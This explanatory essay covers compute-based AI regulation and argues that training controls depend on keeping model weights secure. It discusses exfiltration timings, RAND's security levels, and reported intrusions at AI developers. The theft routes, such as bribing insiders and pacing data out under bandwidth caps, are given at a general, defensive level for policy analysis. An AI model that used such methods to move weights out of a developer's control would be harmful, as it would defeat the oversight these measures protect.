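# Why controlling AI training compute depends on keeping model weights secure

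## How rules on AI training compute work

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that it uses. Most of these rules apply to training, when a developer builds a model on a large cluster of specialised chips. Few apply to the use of the finished model. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without training anything. How much a training rule controls therefore depends on who has the weights.

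The United States began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The European Union and California now impose legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set number of calculations, and some campaigners want a worldwide limit on the size of training runs.

### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a huge arithmetic formula that takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds, and produces numbers that correspond to words. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. They start out random. During training, the computer runs a passage of text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next word fragment with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It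 repeats this over trillions of fragments.

Developers then usually train the model further on smaller, selected datasets to make it follow instructions or do better at a particular job. This is called fine-tuning, and it typically takes much less compute than the main run (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

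Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which measures hardware speed.) A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per word fragment, and inference about two. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A 1,000-fragment answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as about 45 billion such answers.

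A high-end AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years to complete a frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP. Twenty thousand chips could do it in about two months at full speed, though in practice they would take longer. The chips have to keep combining their results as the weights change, which requires very fast connections, so developers tend to put them in one or a few data centres. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

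Unlike training a frontier model, running a single copy of one may take only a few dozen chips. The total compute used for inference across all users is still enormous, and Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its machine-learning workload.

Developers pay for ever larger training runs because larger runs have produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together, although particular skills can still appear abruptly. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, and the rest of the growth came from larger clusters and budgets.

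### Why regulators look at chips

Sastry and his eighteen co-authors, who came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, wrote what is now the standard case for governing AI through compute. They credit T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to see the significance of compute. Their argument rests on four properties of AI hardware that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

Large clusters are detectable. In early 2024 the biggest drew as much power as tens of thousands of American households, filled buildings the size of several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars, and needed permits and large grid connections. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its computers are working on, and most large data centres do ordinary computing. A regulator would therefore need the operator's records to identify a training run. Clusters will also become harder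 to spot if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever physically holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Two users cannot have the same computing time. Data and algorithms are different because copying them costs almost nothing and the original owner cannot take a copy back.

The third property is quantifiability. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and the bandwidth between them, while there is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

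Finally, supply is concentrated in a few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories depend on. Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, which AI developers use for training. These shares can shift, but new competitors emerge slowly because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

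Sastry and colleagues also rate the trained model on the same four scales. It scores high on concentration, because few organisations can build one, but only medium on excludability and low on the other two. This is much of why they want rules that apply earlier, to computing power. They expect any serious regime to regulate the use of AI too, but argue that such rules would not be enough alone, because each copy of a model runs on so little hardware that no authority could reliably find every copy, and because some outputs, such as the design of a new pathogen, can do damage far from the machine that produced them.

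### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds that figure, and classes it as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text consolidated to 27 July 2026). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capability or impact. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notice that the model falls short of the most advanced ones.

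The resulting duties extend well beyond the training run. The developer must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks of its release and use, and report serious incidents. The Act also requires the developer to protect the model, including its weights, and the physical infrastructure against theft. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that they may also apply to a model kept in-house. Under the Commission's non-binding interpretation, people who fine-tune someone else's model take on a provider's obligations only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

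The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The threshold has started to look outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. The July text still uses the 2023 figure.

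California's threshold is ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies above 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, chiefly to publish a safety framework. According to Mondaq's summary of the law, the framework must cover, among other things, cybersecurity practices that keep insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights". Because this requirement covers only unreleased weights, developers remain free to publish them. A transparency report is due by the time a new model reaches any third party. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the exfiltration of weights can count as a "critical safety incident", depending on its consequences.

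SB 53 relies on disclosure and leaves the substance to the developer. As of mid-November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found no state law that required AI laboratories to be audited or set a safety standard for release. The governor had asked officials for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, due that week. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

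There is no longer a federal counterpart. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would finish a 10^26 run in under twelve days. Ansari (2026) records in *Beyond Training* that the order has since been revoked, and finds that neither it, the EU Act nor Britain's emerging, non-statutory code attaches an obligation to inference. For the EU Act, this is true of the threshold more than of the duties. No amount of inference puts a developer above the threshold, but a developer already above it must also deal with risks from the model's use.

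Chip export controls restrict access to hardware without measuring the compute used in individual training runs. On 7 October 2022 the US government barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software for making them. It revised the rules a year later, and at that point they covered data-centre chips but not consumer devices such as gaming cards. The controls set no conditions on how a developer tests, secures or releases a model, and export controls on weights are a separate instrument. An early gap was that customers who could not buy the chips might still rent access to them through a cloud provider. The 2023 executive order tried to narrow this gap by having providers identify foreign customers with very large training jobs.

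### Oversight, denial and a halt

These rules share a lever but serve different aims, and the aims depend to different degrees on the weights staying where they are.

Under oversight, a developer may build and sell a model, but a large training run triggers requirements for testing and safeguards. The EU AI Act is the clearest example. Developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure, and a regulator can demand evidence. California's SB 53 is a lighter version, in which the state mostly asks developers to publish what they do and report what goes wrong. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, as Sastry and colleagues concede, but it is an easy first filter that regulators can apply before there is a model to test.

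Denial means keeping a capability from a particular rival. The American chip controls are the standard example. They apply whether or not a Chinese laboratory tests its models carefully, because their purpose is to slow a geopolitical adversary's technological progress, above all in military capabilities. Denial can work even while the technology advances everywhere, as long as the rival stays behind. Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner and so use up American leverage. Defenders reply that China was already moving to build one before the October 2022 controls. Both sides accept that advanced chips matter and disagree mostly about how long the advantage will last.

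A halt means that nobody trains a model beyond a set size, including the controlling governments and their own companies. No government has enacted one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed design called a "Compute Pause Button". Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI is a co-author. The design would combine limits inside the hardware, such as caps on total FLOP and chips that need a licence to operate, with quotas on chip production and a global registry that tracks chips from factory to user. Audits and inspections would check compliance. The paper acknowledges that several of the hardware mechanisms are not ready and that the political will does not yet exist.

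The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals use for an initial ceiling. The EU uses the same number, but developers that cross the EU threshold must file a notice and start testing, whereas a prohibition at that level would make it unlawful to finish the run. Many companies have already built models of that size or are about to.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time also depends on its aim. European critics call 10^25 outdated because so many models now exceed it, which is a reason to raise it if the Act is meant to single out the most advanced models. Al Ramiah and colleagues worry that a fixed ceiling permits stronger models every year, because better training methods produce more capability from the same compute. They propose that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than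 its predecessors needed, which for a halt means repeatedly lowering the ceiling.

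## Why training controls depend on where the weights are

Compute thresholds, chip quotas and data-centre inspections act on a model while its developer is making it, and have little hold on a copy of the finished weights. The argument that training controls depend on the security of weights has four steps:

1. An actor can use an AI capability on its own terms if it can train a model that has the capability, or if it holds the weights of such a model and can run them.
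2. Training controls prevent only the training.
3. Nobody controls the hardware that it takes to run a copy.
4. Therefore, once somebody has trained a model with the capability, outsiders lack the capability only as long as they lack the weights.

Ordinary customers don't use a model on their own terms. They send questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. The developer can't do any of this when someone runs a private copy.

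Weight containment means that a model's weights stay with the developer and partners who keep them secure. An escape is any event that gives anyone else a usable copy, including theft, a leak or publication by the developer. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a thief can replicate a model's capabilities without doing the research behind them, and can remove many of its safeguards because these are often in the weights themselves.

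The duties that the training run triggered also have little effect on a stolen copy. The EU can order a developer to reduce the risks of a model's use, but the developer can't monitor, update or switch off a copy on somebody else's machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would also not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push AI companies towards safe deployment.

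The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but two of them need qualifying. Premise 1 is that training and copying are separate routes, but having a copy also reduces the compute needed for training. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. The developer could fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or use far more compute to run one, for example by sampling many answers. Fine-tuning and reuse start from already-trained weights, and running a model with more compute needs no further training. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a system that makes many attempts. So someone who obtains weights may be able to build something stronger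 than the model they took, without a training run large enough to cross a threshold.

Premise 3 roughly holds for a few chips but not for many thousands. American chip controls apply regardless of how the buyer plans to use the hardware, so they limit both training and running models in China. But small models already run on laptops. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered whether governments could stop people from running a particular model by building restrictions into nearly all AI chips. They thought this might be feasible, though very difficult, if the model needed more than about 64 cutting-edge chips, but probably impossible if it ran on consumer hardware.

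### Training and running in numbers

As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per weight for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes), and training it takes six. Running takes two because the hardware multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total. *LIMINAL* (2025) includes the same factor of two in its operation counts for Meta's Llama 3 models. Training adds roughly four more to work out how to correct the weights.

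*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Producing one token takes two FLOP per weight, or 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP. The model would therefore have to produce 47 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. A single server with eight GPUs, at an assumed 1,000 tokens a second, would take about 1,500 years to produce that many.

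Training takes three times as many operations per weight and token as running does, so the break-even output is about three times the training data for a model of any size. Developers now train on more data than Meta did in 2024, so the gap has widened.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for any one token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion. All the weights must be in memory, but the amount of arithmetic depends on the active ones, so the formula uses the active number, as do the compute estimates in *UberWeb* (2026).

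| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per output token | Output for the same compute | Time at 1,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^11 | 47 trillion tokens | 1,500 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^10 | 99 trillion tokens | 3,100 years |
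| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 96 trillion tokens | 3,000 years |

The DeepSeek compute figures are estimates from the six-operations rule and leave out the later stages of training. The estimate for V4-Pro is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the omitted stages could put it over.

A recent test suggests that 1,000 tokens a second is a reasonable assumption, at least for the smaller DeepSeek model. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, Huang (2026) ran V4-Flash on one server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, each with two processors. The MI250 is an older chip without the built-in support for four-bit arithmetic that newer ones have. The server produced about 1,042 tokens a second when handling 32 requests at once, and 1,327 when handling 64. Averaged over whole requests, including the time spent processing prompts and finishing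 the last answers, the rates were about 690 and 830. At these speeds, the server would need between 2,000 and 4,500 years to match the compute used to train V4-Flash. Llama 3.1 405B needs about thirty times as much arithmetic per token, so running it at 1,000 tokens a second would require better hardware.

These time spans exaggerate the difference in one respect, because a server generating text leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Each new token depends on the previous one, and the chips spend a lot of time fetching weights from memory. Huang's server could process prompts at about 10,400 tokens a second, ten times faster than it generated text, and at that speed it would match the training compute in about 290 years. Eight high-end chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take about 150 years to perform Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

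A regulator may find it more useful to compare how many chips each task requires. Repeating Llama's training run in three months would take nearly 5,000 such chips at full speed, and more in practice, while running a copy of the model might take eight. Those eight have less than a ten-thousandth of the capacity at which the revoked Biden order required companies to report a computing cluster. A reporting rule strict enough to cover them would also cover many universities, hospitals and small firms. Yet at 1,000 tokens a second, the eight chips would produce 86 million tokens a day. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a thief who wanted to serve millions of users would still have to pay to operate at that scale.

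New hardware could widen the gap further. In some analog and in-memory chips, the memory cells that store the weights also do the multiplying as current passes through them, and some photonic chips multiply with light. These designs suit a finished model, because its weights stay fixed and small errors do little harm to its answers. Training is harder on them because it requires rewriting the weights many times in very small steps. If chips that can run models but not train them spread, there would be more places to run an escaped copy but no more places to train a new model. There would be no reason for training controls to cover these chips, so more of the regime would depend on containment. Scher and Thiergart see a benefit in inference-only chips, since a treaty could let countries keep using AI while restricting training. They say this applies only if the danger comes from training and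 not from the use in question, a condition that no longer holds once a dangerous model has escaped. They also warn that a skilled state might still train models on such chips by approximating the missing operations or moving them to other hardware.

### How earlier authors treated the problem

Several of the people who designed or analysed training controls saw this dependence, and some acknowledged that their proposals did not address it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check that nobody is breaking rules on large training runs. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to test whether the snapshots matched the recorded runs. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain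 to stop anyone from building up a hidden stock of chips. Shavit wanted the system to work even against government hackers.

In his section on limitations, Shavit notes that if somebody trains a model in breach of the rules, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. He writes that preventing the spread of dangerous trained models is "itself a major challenge, and beyond the scope of this ...". He leaves it out partly because using hardware to enforce rules on model use would mean policing people's personal computers, which he considers ethically unacceptable. He therefore concentrates on whether anyone creates the most dangerous models at all.

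Shavit's warning about copying concerns illegal models, but a lawful model is just as easy to copy. The risk to lawful models matters more for oversight, because the regulator expects most developers to comply and finish their runs. His scheme can show that a run followed the rules, but it cannot trace the weights afterwards, so the inspections he describes would not reveal a copy made later. He does suggest that a government could make better security against theft a condition of approving a risky run.

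Shavit takes the international inspection of nuclear material as a precedent. An inspector can detect a theft of enriched uranium by weighing what is left. But someone who steals a model by copying it leaves the original intact, so an inventory of authorised copies would not reveal the theft.

Scher and Thiergart come closest to stating this dependence outright. They examine how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Some agreements would concern how countries use models, such as a promise to run certain safety measures alongside them. To verify that promise, inspectors would have to know about every running copy and confirm that each had the agreed oversight.

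Finding every copy is the harder part if copies can be anywhere. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising answer is to keep the weights in the data centre where the developer trained the model, or in that one and a few others, and to monitor those sites closely. The model would then run only at known sites. They rate the feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years. The security would have to withstand both outside hackers and insiders, including insiders acting for the host country's government, because that government may itself want to cheat on an arms-control agreement. A foreign inspector would also need evidence that the security works, which an ordinary company has little reason to provide.

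Scher and Thiergart list strong weight security among the measures that governments must begin early, and comment that "this may be the only chance to monitor inference". The claim rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could run them, but the chips might not be secure enough to protect the keys. Governments could put most of the world's AI chips under hardware restrictions, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to six years and still miss consumer devices. The "may" is appropriate because most of these technologies are immature and the estimates are the authors' own judgments.

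They also mention a strategy that would need no treaty. If the United States kept its lead through strong chip export controls and very strong security for its weights, it could regulate frontier AI through domestic law without fearing frontier development elsewhere, at least for a while. The strategy needs both parts. Chip controls make it harder for a rival to train an equivalent model, but a rival that stole the weights could skip the training. The controls could then only limit how widely it ran the model.

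*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes containment as part of a broader set of assumptions it calls the "Big Compute" paradigm. Kembery argues that existing policy is based on the expectation that dangerous capabilities will come from high-profile models with closed weights, which companies train and run on large clusters that governments can track. This expectation had an economic basis. If better models need more compute and compute is expensive, only a few companies can build the best ones, and giving away the weights would help their competitors. On this view, companies keep the weights contained out of commercial self-interest, even if no law requires it.

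In his July 2024 dissertation, Kembery expected the paradigm to weaken as smaller, hidden, decentralised and open-weight models spread, along with methods for adding to a model's abilities after training. That same month, Meta published the weights of its 405-billion-parameter model. Meta's decision shows that a developer can use 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and still publish it, though it does not refute the economic reasoning for every company. Ansari cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models make control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete because people can run them outside the few big cloud companies, and Gomes, who argues that restricting access to open weights without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

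### Halts, and misuse by the developer

Keeping weights secure matters less for a training halt than for oversight. If a thief copies an existing model that is below the halt's size limit, more people can use that model, but nobody has a stronger one, and the halt can continue. Oversight is meant to ensure that whoever runs a model uses safeguards, so it fails for that model as soon as the thief has a working copy.

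A halt may still need some containment of weights, depending on what it covers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) favours a worldwide moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems, and includes the security of weights among the research topics for a pause. Anyone who ran a private copy of a frontier model would violate such a moratorium, and inspectors might never find out. A ban on new training alone would avoid this problem, but it would mean accepting whatever people can already do with existing models.

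Even that narrower ban would be vulnerable to a single violation. If one group secretly completed a forbidden run, it could make the kind of undetectable copies Shavit describes, and destroying its cluster afterwards would not remove them. Inspectors would have to catch the run before anyone copied the weights elsewhere.

Escaped models could also make a ban on training harder to maintain. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. They add that AI systems may come to automate some of the research behind these gains. If so, people who held capable escaped models could use them to find training methods that need less compute, and it would become possible sooner to train dangerous models within a fixed compute limit. The size of this effect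 is uncertain and would depend partly on how much hardware those people had.

Another objection to relying on containment is that it does nothing about the people who are supposed to have the weights. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss "model locking", in which the chips encrypt a model's weights during training and nobody can deploy or transfer the model without a third party's approval. They describe it as useful for slowing release, but concede that it would not prevent the laboratory from misusing the model internally. Similarly, even a perfectly guarded data centre would not stop a company or government from using its own model for surveillance or cyberattacks, or from deploying a model it cannot control.

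One scenario in Barnett and Scher's comparison of possible futures is a US national project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. They list limited proliferation as an advantage of the project and rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as low. But they rate the risks of losing control over the AI, war between great powers, and a lasting concentration of power or bad values as high. These ratings are their own judgments, and they advocate a halt. Still, their reasoning does not require any weights to leak, because the dangers come from the project that holds them.

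## Theft of weights by states and criminals

A developer can't keep a model's weights locked away, because the model earns money only while servers hold the weights in memory and answer customers over the internet, and a popular model needs many servers. The developer's researchers also work with the weights, and sometimes another organisation runs the model on its own machines. A thief needs to copy the weights from only one of these places.

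RAND (2024), an American research organisation, still considered weights easier to protect than the other ingredients of a model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, it pointed out that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture (the layout of the network), and that developers take much of their training data from public sources. The weights are far too large to memorise. Most staff and customers also have no need to read them, since they can exchange text with the model through an interface that doesn't reveal the weights.

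### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 525 gigabytes (1.05 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 bytes), which fits on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit a second carries 125 megabytes a second, so it could transfer the file in 70 minutes.

A developer can slow the theft of weights by capping how much data can leave the machines that store them. Halving the cap doubles the time needed to copy the weights out.

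| Cap on outbound traffic | Time to copy 525 GB |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 70 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 12 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 7 weeks |
| 100 kilobits a second | 16 months |

Low caps on outgoing data are conceivable because text takes up little space. A token is roughly four characters of English, so a server that produces 1,000 tokens a second sends out about 4,000 bytes, or 32 kilobits, a second. If the hardware allowed no more than that, copying the weights file through one server would take about four years. But a thousand such servers would together need 32 megabits a second, and a thief who controlled all that traffic could copy the file in a day and a half. The developer would probably notice, because no customers would get answers. A thief who used only 1% of the traffic would be harder to spot but would need five months.

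These calculations cover only text. Images and video need a much higher output limit, and a cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying out a drive that holds the weights. RAND recommends hardware limits on output only for systems that face state attackers, and the experts it consulted disagreed sharply about them. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and place little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

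### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

The SL1 to SL5 scale for rating the security of weights also comes from RAND's report. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion), including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It combined the interviews with published evidence of past attacks on all kinds of computer systems.

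From this they compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that were not public.

Fifteen of the vectors are conventional computer attacks, which fall into four categories: running unauthorised code, obtaining login details, breaking the system that checks those details, and bypassing that system. Five are specific to AI, including distillation, which copies a model's abilities through its outputs. Three reach data or networks that seem inaccessible, such as computers with no internet connection. Seven involve physical access and range from a planted device to a military takeover of the site. Three go through suppliers, and the last five go through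 people, for example by bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting a spy hired. Many of these routes are independent, so a developer with excellent network security may still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each vector in a single operation. They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security. They counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean a complete theft is likely. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

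Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Regular software updates, multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
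| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

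RAND says security levels SL1 to SL4 would each "likely" stop the class of attacker they are meant for, but it claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most operations. In 2024 it considered SL5 unattainable, because some of the equipment did not exist and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. It thought off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

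The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but the higher levels are less certain. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some called unnecessary or infeasible.

This uncertainty matters for training controls because American chip controls are aimed at a state with large intelligence services, and a model that the state could not train for itself would be an obvious top-priority target. Denying that state such models therefore requires security close to SL5. SL3 might be enough to keep weights from most criminals, which is part of what oversight needs. RAND adds that its analysis assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and that weights are much harder to secure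 in a country whose own intelligence services are willing to take them by force or hacking.

### How well developers protect their weights

Developers do not usually publish their level on RAND's scale. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun parts of SL4, while some developers were much further behind. Thiergart knows the companies well because she helps lead a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. However, her estimate is informal and now eighteen months old.

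In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified to a House committee that the United States was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). His assessment is consistent with Thiergart's estimate, since a company at SL2 or SL3 has not prepared for a serious operation by a state.

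Developers' own commitments are hard to translate into a security level. RAND noted in 2024 that several companies had adopted voluntary policies promising stronger security for more capable models, but that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. Since then, companies have described individual measures. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separated parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited staff from US intelligence agencies to watch for internal risks. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors insiders. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

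Several of these measures resemble items in RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and SL4. But a company must meet all of a level's requirements to reach it, and outsiders cannot check most of them. Outsiders can also learn little from turnstiles about how many machines hold the weights or how quickly data can leave those machines.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that staff had warned the leadership about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and that some believed management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects. For a time, it also lacked regular security reviews of some internal tools, including the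 isolated environments where researchers test new models.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, now reviews its internal tools regularly, and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It also said the shared code store does not contain the model weights. In August 2026, according to one of the sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. The complaints are evidence of weak security habits in the past more than of a way to reach the weights today. Still, OpenAI was probably not close to SL4 before August 2026, since it had to make such a large change.

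### The public record of theft

Few cases of stolen weights are publicly known. Around the start of October 2026, Reuters reporter Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of Chinese companies training their own systems on the outputs of American models, but that hardly anyone had reported the theft of the weights themselves. RAND's report mentions one or two leading models whose weights got out irreversibly by early 2024, but describes these as leaks.

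The better-documented thefts and intrusions involve material other than weights. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. Thiergart had already cited the case as a warning, because the engineer was able to leave with the documents despite Google's strong reputation for security.

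In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing that NDTV describes, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer called the alleged conduct out of character and, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, stressed that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarizes a Vox article.

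Two small security companies also got into the systems of leading developers in 2026. Three researchers from Hacktron AI said they used an Anthropic model in July to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. In late October the startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and read Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records. Neither company claims to have obtained weights. But if a small team without government backing can get that far into a developer's network, a state can presumably get at least as far.

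Anthropic warned investors about these dangers in its IPO filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company said states or insiders could gain access to its proprietary data, including information about its models. According to Constantin, Anthropic also said in the filing that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such documents, but these applications were reported as actual events, and they correspond to one of RAND's five human vectors.

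On 29 April 2026 Republican Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their letter, reproduced in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), contains nine questions. The senators asked each company whether it believed it could robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, how many people had privileged access to them, and how that number had changed. They also asked how many Chinese nationals it employed and whether it had a policy of telling the government about a suspected theft. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* emphasises that the questions concern insiders as much as hackers.

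The senators asked for written answers by 26 May. No company appears to have published its reply, and the answers may well be too sensitive to publish. A count of the people with access to the weights would help place a company on RAND's scale, but it would also help an intelligence service decide how much effort to put into recruiting one of them.

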